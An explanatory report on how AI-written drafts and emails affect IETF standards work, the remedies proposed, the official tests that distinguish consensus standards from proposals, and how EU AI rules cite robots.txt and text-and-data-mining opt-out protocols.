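Few people can do that reading. *The Web We Weave*, by Khare, Karan and colleagues, analyzes 2.1 million emails sent to IETF lists from 2000 to 2019. The top tenth of participants, ranked by how much they link people who don't otherwise reply to one another, sent about 44% of the messages. *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026), an analysis of the IETF and W3C from 2004 to 2023 by the Sodestream research project, concludes that the standards community is broadly becoming smaller and producing fewer documents, although participation in W3C has risen lately. The decline mostly predates AI drafting, which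 adds work for a group that was already shrinking.

Nick Hilliard described the effect on 7 February, in an email that started a long thread on the same list. Two or so of Hilliard's working groups had been receiving messages that looked like pasted AI output, badly thought through and followed by oddly polite apologies. Hilliard feared that experts would burn out from spending time answering messages that an AI tool can write in seconds. Kathleen Moriarty compared this to teaching in her reply, saying that she tells her students she cannot be the first person to read their assignments.

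The last part of the argument concerns outsiders. More polished drafts give journalists, buyers and search tools more documents to mistake for standards.

Mark Nottingham of Cloudflare put these points together on 23 July 2026, at a session of the IRTF's research group on standard-setting. Nottingham argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation* that the IETF's authority comes from its pool of experts, and that AI tools let in bad actors, people who don't want to make an effort, and "shower ideas". If experts leave as a result, the IETF loses that authority, so its openness "may be a vulnerability". Nottingham adds that it is hard to recommend "taking serious work to a circus."

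The IETF's use of rough consensus makes this worse in one respect, because a group has to answer every serious objection. An AI tool can keep producing plausible objections, and someone who understands the protocol has to work out which ones are valid. Chairs can refuse to reopen settled questions, but they can't dismiss a new technical point just because a machine probably wrote it.

The same slides also list benefits of AI, such as translating contributions and helping busy people catch up, and present two AI tools Nottingham built for IETF participants. The vulnerability argument appears under a heading phrased as a question, "an Existential Threat?"

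### Measuring AI-written drafts

At the same session, Jaime Jiménez of Ericsson presented the best available test of how much AI writing has reached the drafts, described in *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (Jiménez, 2026). A program takes an excerpt of a few pages from each draft and calculates statistics such as average word length and the frequency of common filler words. It then gives the excerpt and statistics to four AI models, which each score the prose for uniformity, hedging, specificity, depth and originality. The program combines the scores into an estimate of AI authorship and a verdict of clear, review or flagged.

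Jiménez ran an earlier version, with different models, on 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026. Machine-like style was limited and did not seem to be growing, though Jiménez thought it was too early to be sure. AI use appeared to be getting more common, but authors probably edited the text before submitting it.

The scores followed subject matter closely. The median draft scored 56% in the group labelled "dmsc" and 12% in the CBOR group, which defines a compact data format. Jiménez attributes this to abstract prose about frameworks and management looking more like AI writing than descriptions of byte layouts do. That is probably part of the reason, but people who write drafts about AI may also use AI more, and the scores don't show how much each effect contributes.

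The program also wrongly flags people who write English as a second language more often than others. But Jiménez told the models to lean towards "probably human" and now thinks the results are too lenient. The slides report no test on drafts whose authorship was already known, so nobody can say how many AI-written drafts the program misses. The program is useful for watching trends, but using it to reject anyone's draft would be unfair.

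Nottingham says in slides that groups are "being flooded" with AI-generated drafts. This is compatible with Jiménez's findings, because Jiménez measured style, and a hundred well-edited AI drafts would pass as human-written while still taking up reviewers' time. Nottingham was describing the experience of taking part and gave no count. Much of participants' frustration is also about email, which Jiménez did not study. Participants' reports are good evidence that some groups have a problem, but poor evidence of its size across the IETF.

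Submission counts would be more conclusive, but the figures are ambiguous. The 1,473 drafts come to about 370 a month, and the slides don't specify whether they include revisions. Jiménez says the program is currently limited to first versions. If the earlier run was too, then authors were posting several times as many new drafts as the 50 to 80 a month that Huston reported in 2024. If the run included revisions, the rate is close to Huston's figure of 350 a month for submissions of all kinds, and little has changed.

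In mid-November, the IETF's *Internet-Drafts submitted during the last 7 days* listed 145 active drafts, plus 18 that had already reached the steering group. Of the first 110 active drafts, 21 have "agent" in their file name or title. All 21 are individual drafts, and six are first versions. The week was unusually busy because the IETF stops accepting most drafts for about two weeks before each meeting and had just started accepting them again. The count shows that agents are a popular subject, but it doesn't measure how many drafts were written with AI, since a person can write about AI agents without using AI.

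Counting file names also overstates the number of separate ideas. In July, the IETF page for a proposed working group, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, listed 12 related drafts. Two had the same title because the author had reposted the proposal under a new file name.

### The case for open entry

Posting a draft is the only stage of the IETF process at which a newcomer has the same rights as a veteran. Influence is already concentrated at the later stages. Bucknall and colleagues cite a figure of 32% to 42% of drafts for the most influential tenth of participants. That figure comes from a study by Khare and colleagues, who measured influence by a person's position in the email network. They also tried to predict which of 11,632 drafts a working group would adopt. The draft authors' position in that network was one of the best predictors, although the predictions were only moderately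 accurate.

This doesn't prove favouritism, since people who have taken part for years probably write better drafts and know what a group wants. The concentration was also easing. Removing the top 5% of participants cut the main network of correspondents by more than half in 2000–2004, but by 2015–2019 it took removing about 15%. Still, restricting submission would add to the advantage insiders already have. It would also duplicate a filter that works, because a draft that no group adopts rarely goes further.

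Defenders of open submission often point to ideas from outsiders. RFC 9309 started as an individual draft, but its authors included Google employees, who could easily have found a sponsor. A barrier would exclude people without such contacts, and it is hard to know how many good ideas they have, because the current system adopts few of their ideas.

The public record is a stronger reason to keep submission open, since it let outsiders check the claims about IPv8. Restricting submission would protect the IETF's reputation more than it would protect readers. If the IETF refused a draft, its authors could still promote it through press releases, as VeritasChain does, and no neutral database would show who had agreed to it.

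Openness also matters to people who don't write English easily. APNIC's blog post *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026) notes that internet governance is conducted overwhelmingly in English, and welcomes tools that help people express their ideas in English. A rule against AI-written text would hurt these participants most. Requiring submissions to go through national delegations, as at ISO, would prevent a flood of submissions, but would be slower and more expensive.

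### What the remedies would fix

Proposals to restrict drafts address two separate problems, reviewers' lack of time and outsiders' misunderstanding of a draft's status. Most remedies help with only one.

| Remedy | Effect on reviewers' time | Effect on outsiders' misreading | Cost to newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI use | Some, if authors are honest | None | Low, unless readers ignore every draft that discloses it |
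| Discounting drafts until a group agrees on use cases | Large, within working groups | None | Moderate, since they must join the discussion first |
| Requiring a sponsor for a first draft | Some | Mixed, since a sponsor can look like an endorser | High for people without contacts |
| Clearer labels in the file | None | Large for people who open the file | None |
| Hosting individual drafts elsewhere | Little | Some | Low, but their drafts would be harder to find |

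Disclosure got the most attention on the mailing list in February. Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to disclose the use of AI tools to write drafts, but not emails. Cheng Li of Huawei agreed and found it unprofessional to be handed an AI-generated document that no human had checked. Steele suggested a section naming the models an author had used. John Levine asked what would happen when people lied. He expected this from people who wrote the worst drafts, either because their English was too poor to understand the rule or because an employer paid them a bonus for publishing an RFC.

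Levine's objection is hard to answer, because Jiménez's program can't reliably catch a false statement. Disclosure would still help honest authors and their readers. It would also give chairs a clear breach to act on when someone admits to lying. But if almost everyone uses AI, disclosure may become as meaningless as website cookie banners, a comparison made later in the discussion.

Some participants wanted to go further. Phillip Hallam-Baker argued that the IETF might be unable to accept AI-written drafts, because the person who typed the prompt can't know whether the output infringes someone's copyright. Participants did not settle that legal question in the thread. One suggested declining AI help as the lowest-risk course, and another replied that the IETF could only ask contributors to state whether they had used AI. George Michaelson warned that any rule for stalling or rejecting drafts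 would need careful definition and would probably lead to appeals. Brian Carpenter added that AI isn't automatically bad and could, for example, check a protocol's design for errors.

Carpenter (2026) has since drafted a disclosure rule in *Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship*. The guidelines would make authors fully responsible for AI-generated content and bar them from crediting an AI tool as an author. Authors would not have to mention help with grammar or translation, but would be expected to disclose it if AI had created a substantial part of the text. The June version marks this disclosure requirement as an open issue. The guidelines also apply only to finished RFCs, so they would not cover the drafts that reviewers complain about.

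Nottingham suggests that a working group give little weight to any draft until the group has agreed on the problem to solve. This would remove the advantage of arriving first with a long, complete-looking design, which AI tools make easy to produce. Anyone could still post a draft, and newcomers could still argue about the use cases. But AI can also produce large numbers of use cases, and the group would have to discuss those.

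The IETF has already done something similar for AI agents. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a session the IETF held in March to survey competing proposals and identify useful work for the IETF, not to form a group. A draft on use cases and requirements for AI agents appeared in May and had reached its eighth version by 2 November, according to the IETF's directory of current drafts. If a group agreed on a text of this kind, it could quickly reject an unsuitable protocol and give its reasons.

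**Sponsorship** would require first-time authors to find an established participant to vouch for their drafts. The IETF already requires a sponsor much later, when an individual draft goes to the steering group without a working group. Requiring one at the start would restore some of the lost effort, but it would help only if sponsors read the drafts carefully, and then they would be doing the reviewers' work. The rule also wouldn't cover repeat authors. In the November list, several surnames appear on three drafts each, and Thain's IPv8 proposal came with nine companion drafts. Limiting the number of drafts per author would address this more directly and wouldn't require newcomers to know anyone.

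**Clearer labels** would be the least burdensome option. The IETF could add its database's "not endorsed" notice to the paragraph it already requires in every draft, so that copies on other servers would carry it too. Citations would still omit the notice, and some readers would skip it. One of Nottingham's tools gives AI assistants instructions on the same point, including that "unadopted drafts have no IETF status," but it helps only people who install it.

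**Separate hosting** would take individual drafts off the IETF's main site. W3C already separates its Community Group reports from its standards, but people still confuse the two. Moving them would also split a document's history whenever a working group adopted it, and weaken the public record that makes false claims easy to check.

The best combination is to leave posting open, put the warning in the file, and let working groups give little weight to drafts that arrive before the group has agreed on the problem. The warning would help outsiders, the lower weight would help reviewers, and neither requires detecting AI-written drafts. If better counts showed that the number of new drafts had grown several times over, a limit per author would be worth adding.

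### Farrell and Feng's draft on AI in discussions

None of these remedies does much about email, which is where Hilliard's complaint started. Farrell and Feng (2026) take up that problem in *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions*. The draft grew out of a disagreement on a mailing list. Feng had explained using AI to express independently developed ideas, and Farrell had judged the result to be machine-written and stopped replying. APNIC's post describes the draft as also covering AI text in Internet-Drafts, but the draft expressly excludes it because extra copyright and patent rules apply.

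Farrell lists some telltale phrases in AI-written messages, but his main worry is that the senders never seem unsure. They don't ask what someone meant, perhaps because the tool has picked a likely meaning and carried on from there. A reader who suspects this can't tell whether there is a person to talk to, and Farrell thinks the only rational response is to treat such messages like spam. He accepts that ignoring them won't work if they become common.

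Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, reads the original messages and decides on a position before asking an AI tool to write it in English. Feng then checks that the text says what was meant, as the tool often makes a firm opinion sound balanced. This is a responsible way to use AI, but to others it can look the same as using AI to come up with the position. The authors recognise that this confusion harms careful users as well as careless ones. They disagree on whether it would be good if AI text became impossible to spot.

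They make modest recommendations for participants, who should form their own view first, check that the AI hasn't changed it, be open about how they used it, and feel free to ask others politely whether they did the same. Their firmest recommendation is that the IETF develop guidelines, because otherwise people may lose confidence in its email discussions. They also record objections, including that a ban won't work, that newcomers won't know about any policy, and that a wiki page might suit a changing subject better than an RFC. Farrell doesn't expect the draft to become an RFC.

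Attitudes toward AI text have changed faster than the rules. APNIC's post describes a shift, over about two years, from a strong presumption against AI text to suggestions that careful use may be a net benefit, though opinion is still clearly divided. In August, Farrell and Feng's text was still an individual draft, and the guidelines they called for did not yet exist. Posting was still open in mid-November, when the IETF's weekly list included dozens of individual drafts.

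## Tests that separate a consensus standard from a proposal

Anyone can post a draft, so readers have to work out which documents have real agreement behind them. Governments faced this problem long before AI, because they refer to privately written documents when they buy and regulate products. Governments and standards bodies have produced several official tests, and the criteria overlap enough that a reader can turn them into a short list of questions for any document.

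### Circular A-119

The main American test comes from Circular A-119, an instruction to federal agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It implements the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which requires agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that chooses its own standard must explain why in a report submitted through NIST.

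Agencies therefore need to know which bodies qualify. In the revision that took effect in January 2016, OMB (2016) lists five attributes:

- Openness: interested parties get meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination.
- Balance: a broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body has public written rules, gives notice of meetings, allows enough time to review drafts, lets participants see each other's objections and resolves conflicts fairly.
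- Appeals: someone impartial hears procedural appeals.
- Consensus: there is general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, and the body considers objections fairly and openly.

If a standard includes patented technology, the body also needs a clear and accessible policy on licensing it.

Public comments changed some of this wording. OMB had proposed that bodies offer opportunities to participate "at all stages", but dropped the phrase after many commenters worried about the burden. It added the words about a single interest because others argued that the purpose of balance was to prevent domination. The appeals attribute covers only procedure, while the IETF also hears appeals over serious technical mistakes.

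OMB allows an agency to use another standard if no suitable consensus standard exists. If the existing consensus standards would be impractical, OMB tells agencies to consider specifications that are widely used in the market before they turn to a government-only standard. A federal agency could therefore require the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in a contract even if MCP is not a consensus standard.

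### The WTO's six principles

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. The treaty does not list the bodies that write international standards. In November 2000, the WTO committee responsible for the treaty adopted six principles for developing international standards, which OMB reprints in an annex to the circular.

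| Principle | What it asks of a standards body |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Early notice of new work, access to drafts and time for written comments |
| Openness | Membership open to relevant bodies from all WTO members, at every stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | No favouring of particular suppliers, countries or regions, and an attempt to reconcile conflicting views |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards that meet regulatory and market needs without distorting competition |
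| Coherence | No duplication of other international bodies' work |
| Development dimension | Practical help so that developing countries can take part |

The last two have no counterpart among the five American attributes. The WTO principles, in turn, do not mention appeals.

Governments disagree about what the decision implies. Weiss (2016) reads it to mean that the process used to develop a standard makes it international, not the name of the body that issued it. Weiss was writing for ASTM International, an American standards developer that benefits from this reading, but the text of the decision supports it. OMB takes much the same view, and accepts that a consensus standard may count as international if its developers followed the six principles. EU law names only ISO, IEC and the ITU. It could therefore be argued that RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, is international under US policy,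 but not under EU law.

### Annex II of the EU regulation

The EU's short list omits the IETF and W3C, whose documents public buyers can hardly avoid citing when they order a computer network. Article 13 of *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* therefore lets the European Commission "identify" specifications from other organisations for use in public procurement, after consulting a platform of standards bodies, member states and other interested parties. According to the Commission's *Identification of ICT specifications*, the aims include more competition and less dependence on a single supplier.

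Annex II of *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) contains the criteria, in four groups.

1. Market acceptance. Working products from different vendors can demonstrate it, and those products must not hamper interoperability with existing European or international standards.
2. Coherence. The specification must not conflict with European standards. It has to cover an area where nobody expects a new one soon, or where the existing ones are obsolete or never caught on.
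3. Process. A non-profit membership organisation must have developed the specification through open decision-making and consensus, which the annex defines in nearly the same words as ISO/IEC's Guide 2. The organisation must have archived its discussions, sought a balance of participants and responded to comments.
4. The document itself. Someone must guarantee long-term maintenance, the text must be available on reasonable terms, and patent holders must license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The text also has to be detailed enough for competing firms to build products that work together.

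The phrase "membership organisation" fits W3C better than the IETF, which has no members. In a decision on several specifications, the European Commission (2016) described compliance with Annex II as a guarantee that their developers had followed WTO-recognised principles of openness and fairness. Identifying a specification helps a public authority write a tender but does not give a product the presumption of conformity that a cited harmonised standard gives.

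### OpenStand

Standards bodies wrote the fourth test. In August 2012 the leaders of the IETF, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), the Internet Society, W3C and the IEEE Standards Association signed a joint statement called OpenStand. RFC 6852, *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills and colleagues, 2013), reproduces the statement.

The statement has five parts: cooperation between standards organisations, adherence to five principles of process, commitment to technical merit and interoperability, availability of the text to all, and voluntary adoption. The five principles, which are close to OMB's list, are due process, broad consensus, transparency, balance and openness.

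The commentary *Leading Standards Organizations Assert Principles of a “New Global Standards Paradigm”* describes the list of principles as puzzling at first, because most of it appears in nearly every definition of good practice. The new element is the claim in the IETF's announcement that markets drive the worldwide use of standards "regardless of their formal status within traditional bodies of national representation". The signatories were arguing that their documents deserve the same respect as ISO's.

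Nobody checks whether an organisation that supports OpenStand follows it. W3C (2012) published a comparison of its procedures with the principles about six weeks after signing. This is more than most supporters would do, but it is still a self-assessment.

### Where the tests disagree

| | Circular A-119 | WTO principles | Annex II | OpenStand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | US federal agencies | Governments writing technical regulations | EU public buyers | Standards bodies |
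| Who should be able to take part | Interested parties | Relevant bodies from every WTO member | Interested parties in the affected markets | Interested and informed parties |
| Appeals | Required, on procedure | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| Wide use | One factor among many | Not required | Required | Measures success after publication |

ISO and IEC differ most clearly from the IETF in national representation. Under the WTO decision, the standards bodies of one country that have accepted the WTO's code of practice should, wherever possible, take part through a single delegation. ISO and IEC work this way. At the IETF, an engineer from a country with no active delegation can join a mailing list, but governments have no formal representation. Each arrangement excludes participants the other admits, so neither is the obvious measure of legitimacy.

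The disagreement about market acceptance matters more in practice. A new W3C Recommendation could satisfy the American definition on the day W3C publishes it but fail Annex II because too few vendors sell products that use it. Under Annex II, use counts as evidence that a specification is safe to put in a tender, which is reasonable for a buyer who wants more than one supplier. But Annex II also has process requirements, so it doesn't support the argument that wide use alone makes something a standard.

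MCP shows that these tests can give different results. It would easily pass the market test, since rival companies all support it. It would probably fail OMB's balance attribute, because two employees of one company can veto any change, and the appeals attribute, because nobody outside the project hears appeals. OpenStand's balance requirement is weaker, since it only rules out standards work that one party "exclusively" dominates. MCP's supporters could argue that the project meets this requirement because six other core maintainers have votes.

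### Which tests are changing

The EU's is the only one of the four being revised. On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for the open-source policy group OpenForum Europe, lists the problems that prompted the proposal, including uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and slow adaptation to software.

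The Commission's proposal to revise Regulation 1025/2012 would make it harder to judge a document by its publisher. *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), from the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ, reports that the Commission could send standardisation requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission also wants wider use of outside specifications, under defined conditions, and "interim deliverables" that companies could use to support conformity before a full standard is ready. The Commission estimates that its measures would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

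Other parts of the proposal would make the procedure easier to check. Standards bodies would have to publish a list of everyone who took part in developing each standard. Nobody outside JTC 21 can see such a list today. The list would be more useful if it named experts' employers and not only the national bodies that appointed them. The proposal would also create repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law.

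None of this is in force. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the text, and Annex II applies as it stands until they agree. On 3 December, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) was still calling for stronger representation of small firms in the text. The IAB (2025) had published comments on the revision a year earlier.

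The WTO decision dates from 2000. OpenStand's text is in an RFC, which nobody can edit after publication, so a change would need a new document. OMB set a January 2021 deadline for reviewing Circular A-119, and readers should confirm that OMB has not replaced the 2016 text before relying on it.

### Seven questions to ask about a document

The official tests assess organisations, and applying them properly takes weeks. Someone reading a document usually needs a quicker answer. These seven questions draw on the criteria the tests share, and readers can normally answer most of them from the publisher's website.

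1. Who published it? The answer shows whose records to check next. It is not evidence of agreement, because the IETF, W3C and ISO all publish documents that they have not approved as standards.
2. Which recorded decision approved it, and as what? A reader should look for a dated decision by a body other than the author, such as the steering group's approval of an RFC or a ballot of national bodies.
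3. Who could object, and who would hear an appeal? The body's rules answer this. An appeal to the people who made the decision is worth less than one to somebody else.
4. Is it current? Drafts expire, new editions replace old ones, and some ISO documents have a maximum life of six years.
5. Who controls changes? A contract that names a text without its date or version gives this person or group the power to change the contract's requirements.
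6. Are there independent implementations? Annex II's test is a good one: working products from different vendors. Products from the author's own company don't count.
7. Does a law cite it? The answer is in the law or the official register, not in the document's own reference list.

The answers about approval and objections determine whether a document is a consensus standard. If no standards body has recorded its approval, the document is a proposal, even if many companies use it. If a body approved it but outsiders had no way to object, the approval shows only the publisher's own agreement. The remaining answers help a reader decide how far to rely on the text.

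The publisher's live record is better evidence of a document's status than the document's own file. Thain's IPv8 source file had "true" in its consensus field, while the IETF's database had "unknown". The date of the check is also worth recording, since EN 18286 went from draft to cited standard within five months.

When the record is unclear, it is safer to treat the document as a proposal. Doubting a real standard wastes an hour on an email or a search, but a draft mistaken for a standard may end up in a contract that lasts for years.

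### Reading IETF records

IETF documents need extra care because the IETF publishes so much of its unfinished work. One of the tools that Nottingham presented in July gives AI assistants rules for interpreting IETF records, and the rules work just as well for people. Nottingham describes them as personal opinions, not IETF policy.

Two tests settle most cases. The first is whether a draft has been adopted, since unadopted drafts have no IETF status. The prefix in a draft's name shows its place in the process, but not how much weight it deserves. The second is which stream an RFC came from, because not every RFC is a consensus standard.

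The other rules concern claims about what a group "decided":

- Agreement among the most vocal participants is a sign of where a group is heading, but nothing is decided until a chair declares it.
- A poll during a meeting only gauges the mood in the room.
- A chair can reopen a point on which a group has reached consensus, and a working group's agreement is not the IETF's agreement.
- A participant's email address does not show which company's position, if any, that person is presenting.
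- An exploratory session means that people are considering a topic, not that the IETF is working on it.

If a Google employee spoke in favour of something and nobody objected, a journalist who followed these rules would not report that "Google and the IETF agreed" on it.

### Eight documents compared

The table applies the questions to documents from earlier sections, as of early December 2026. The legal column covers only the EU's rules on AI, since the answer can differ between countries.

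| Document and publisher | Approval | Objections and appeals | Current? | Who controls changes | Independent implementations | EU legal citation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 9309 (IETF) | IETF steering group, 2022 | Open to anyone, with appeals up to the IAB | Yes | IETF, through a new RFC | Yes, including major search engines | In a code of practice, not a law | Consensus standard |
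| draft-ietf-aipref-vocab (IETF) | Working group adoption only | Open to anyone, with appeals | Unfinished draft | Working group | Not established | No | Proposal |
| IPv8 draft (Thain, on the IETF's site) | None | No decision to appeal against | Expired in October | Author | None known | No | Proposal |
| "Protocol" (W3C Community Group) | None by W3C | Under the group's own rules | Draft | Community Group | Not established | No | Proposal |
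| Model Context Protocol (its own project) | Its core maintainers only | Anyone can comment, but no outside appeal | Yes, July 2026 version | Core maintainers, with a veto for two leads | Yes, many | No | De facto standard, still a proposal |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO and IEC) | Ballot of national bodies, 2023 | Through national bodies, with appeals | Yes, 2023 edition | SC 42 and national bodies | Yes, certified organisations | Not for the AI Act | Consensus standard |
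| EN 18286 (CEN and CENELEC) | Formal vote of national bodies, June 2026 | Through national bodies | Yes, 2026 edition | JTC 21 and national bodies | Too new to judge | Yes, since 14 October | Consensus standard |
| prEN 18228 (CEN and CENELEC) | None yet | Through national bodies | Draft, in enquiry from May | JTC 21 | Too early | No | Proposal |

Apart from lacking approval, the five proposals have little in common. The AI Preferences working group must answer objections to its draft, while Thain never had to answer any. A company planning its crawler for next year therefore has good reason to follow the AI Preferences draft and ignore Thain's proposal.

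A document can also pass a test imperfectly. Under Annex II, a standards body should seek out all the relevant categories of participants. The IETF lets anyone take part but reserves no places for groups that don't turn up. A reader could fairly criticize RFC 9309 for a lack of balance, but this weakness isn't enough to make it a proposal.

The question about implementations suits protocols better than management standards. Testers can check whether two web crawlers read the same file the same way. A company implements ISO/IEC 42001 by organising itself to meet the standard's requirements, and two certified companies may do so very differently. For management standards, the nearest equivalent to an implementation is a certificate from an accredited auditor.

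### Hard cases

RFC 6852, which contains the OpenStand principles, was approved only as an Informational RFC, even though its listed authors include the IETF chair, the IAB chair and W3C's chief executive. According to its status note, the IAB reached consensus on it and considered it valuable as a permanent record, but it is "not a candidate for any level of Internet Standard".

An Informational RFC from the IETF stream is harder to classify. A recent one with detailed technical requirements almost meets the definition of a consensus standard, since the IETF reached rough consensus on it and objectors could appeal. But the IETF agreed only to publish the text as information, which is why the question about approval ends with "and as what?" A buyer who wants to require such a document should cite it as a specification and give separate reasons for choosing it.

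The ISO logo on an International Workshop Agreement is misleading because the workshop's participants approve the document, not national bodies. ISO also allows competing agreements, which is hard to reconcile with the WTO's coherence principle. An agreement of this kind is best described as a proposal that a named group of organisations supports. That support can carry considerable weight if the group includes suppliers, customers and regulators from several continents, but it means little more than a joint press release if the group is a few companies selling the same product.

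A European Standard that CEN and CENELEC publish without a formal vote, under their October 2025 shortcut, is harder to classify. The positive enquiry is a recorded decision by a recognised body, and the result is a standard under EU law. But CEN and CENELEC leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, whereas Circular A-119 calls for a body to consider objections while it develops consensus.

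The document would therefore be a consensus standard with unanswered objections. A reader could spot one in a catalogue that records each stage, because its entry would go from the enquiry to publication without a formal vote. The reader could then ask a national body which comments remain open and whether any concern the clauses that matter to them.

### Quality needs a separate check

The answers to the seven questions don't show whether a document is well designed. Most of the Open Systems Interconnection protocols never came into wide use even though ISO approved them, while MCP works well for many engineers without such approval.

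The American and European tests both assess quality separately from process. OMB asks agencies to consider how well a standard protects public health and safety, whether its wording is clear, whether small firms can comply, and whether technology has advanced since the last revision. Annex II requires advanced scientific and technological foundations. Judging these points requires knowledge of the subject and can't be done from the document's status page.

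OMB advises that standards for terminology or methods of measurement, which rest mainly on evidence, ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. Most AI governance standards are in the second group. For example, an agency that required ISO/IEC 42001 would still have to decide how much risk its suppliers may accept.

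## How laws, regulators and AI developers cite specifications

When a law, a code of practice or a company policy refers to a specification, the wording of the reference determines which text people have to follow and who decides whether a text qualifies. Recent references in AI governance range from naming a single numbered document to using phrases that nobody has defined.

### Robots.txt in the EU code of practice

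The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Since 2019 that law has let companies copy publicly available works for *text and data mining* (TDM), the automated analysis of content, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Opt-outs for online content can be machine-readable.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they meet this duty. Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter contains two commitments on opt-outs. The European Commission reprinted the measure in a questionnaire. *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), from Open Future, a European think tank that works on copyright and AI, contains the questionnaire and the think tank's answers.

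The first commitment is to use crawlers that follow robots.txt as specified in RFC 9309. This is a good reference because the number identifies one text, which is free to read and will never change, and the IETF approved it through a process in which anyone could object.

The same commitment covers any later version that the IETF "demonstrates" to be technically feasible and implementable by both AI providers and rightsholders. This condition prevents an unusable version from changing signatories' obligations. But the IETF has no regular step for demonstrating this, since a Proposed Standard usually doesn't need a working implementation. A signatory that disliked a new version could argue that the IETF had approved it without the required demonstration.

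The commitment also covers less than it seems to, because a crawler could obey RFC 9309 exactly and still ignore Kelley's proposed opt-out signal. A crawler that follows RFC 9309 looks for rules addressed to its own name and, if there are none, obeys the rules addressed to all crawlers. Kelley's signal puts a purpose where the crawler looks for a name.

### The clause on other protocols

The second commitment in Measure 1.3 is to comply with "other appropriate machine-readable protocols", and a protocol can qualify in two ways.

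One way for a specification to qualify is adoption by an international or European standardisation organisation. If that term has the same meaning as in the EU's standardisation regulation, it covers ISO, IEC and the ITU but not the IETF or W3C. A finished standard from the IETF's AI Preferences group would then qualify only if it counted as a later version of robots.txt or qualified in the other way.

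A protocol that no standards body has adopted can also qualify. It must be state of the art, including being technically implementable, and widely adopted by rightsholders, taking account of different cultural sectors. It must also be "generally agreed" through an inclusive EU-level process involving rightsholders, AI providers and others. The Code describes this as a more immediate solution while standards are being developed.

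The Code thus allows for proposals by design, which leaves someone to judge how mature a proposal is, how many people use it and whether enough of the right people agree with it. A standards body's procedure normally settles the last question, but here the Commission had to set up its own.

### Seven candidates and how the Commission assessed them

The Commission ran its survey from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. It planned to hold an information session, a workshop on its draft assessment of the protocols, and a second workshop to reach general agreement, and then to publish a list. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission intended to review the list at least every two years.

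The seven candidates came from a 2025 study by the EU Intellectual Property Office. The last column gives Open Future's account of their use.

| Candidate | Who publishes it | Status | Use, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | A W3C Community Group | Proposal | Limited, mainly by news publishers close to its development |
| C2PA's TDM assertions | The C2PA coalition | Proposal | Limited, though other parts of C2PA are spreading |
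| ai.txt | Spawning, a start-up | Proposal | Very limited; apparently no longer maintained |
| Do Not Train registry | Spawning | A company's database | Several million early entries; no longer publicly accessible |
| JPEG Trust | ISO and IEC | International Standard, first published in 2025 | No experience of it |
| TDM.ai | Liccium, a company | Proposal | Not yet in use |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | Valunode, a company | Proposal | No experience of it |

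TDM.ai can easily be mistaken for an ISO standard because it uses one, the International Standard Content Code, to identify works. The code is calculated from the content itself, so the opt-out survives if someone strips the file's metadata.

The questionnaire asked respondents to rate each candidate on seven points:

- maturity and documentation
- use of recent technology
- technical feasibility
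- suitability for the type of content
- resistance to tampering
- ability to handle large volumes
- ability to distinguish between different uses

It also asked how widely rightsholders used each one. It did not ask who could help write a protocol, who controls changes to it or who would maintain it. Annex II of the standardisation regulation, the Commission's own test for public procurement, covers all three. Two of the seven candidates already appeared to be abandoned, so a question about maintenance would have been useful.

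Open Future's answers come from Paul Keller, who co-edits the AI Preferences group's vocabulary draft and so has a stake in a different solution. But *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, similarly finds that none of the seven has significant market adoption, or enough maturity and legal certainty to become a broadly accepted standard. If that is right, none of the unstandardised candidates meets the Code's requirement of wide adoption.

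### No agreement by the autumn

The workshop on the draft assessment took place on 2 June 2026, and the Commission had published a summary report by 10 June, according to *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies. CEPIC's summary of the earlier survey, *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, reports "strong disagreement". CEPIC itself wanted the Commission to recognise another format, the IPTC metadata that many photographs already carry.

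The technology industry objected to the process as well as to the candidates. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), reports that disagreement at the June workshop led the Commission to delay the second one, and criticizes the Commission for excluding technology trade associations. The questionnaire confirms the exclusion, since its exhaustive list of eligible participants includes rightsholders' associations but not AI developers' associations. However, the Commission invited every model provider that had signed the Code, so the largest developers could speak for themselves. The list also left out academics and independent experts, so the process was narrower than an IETF working group, where any individual can object.

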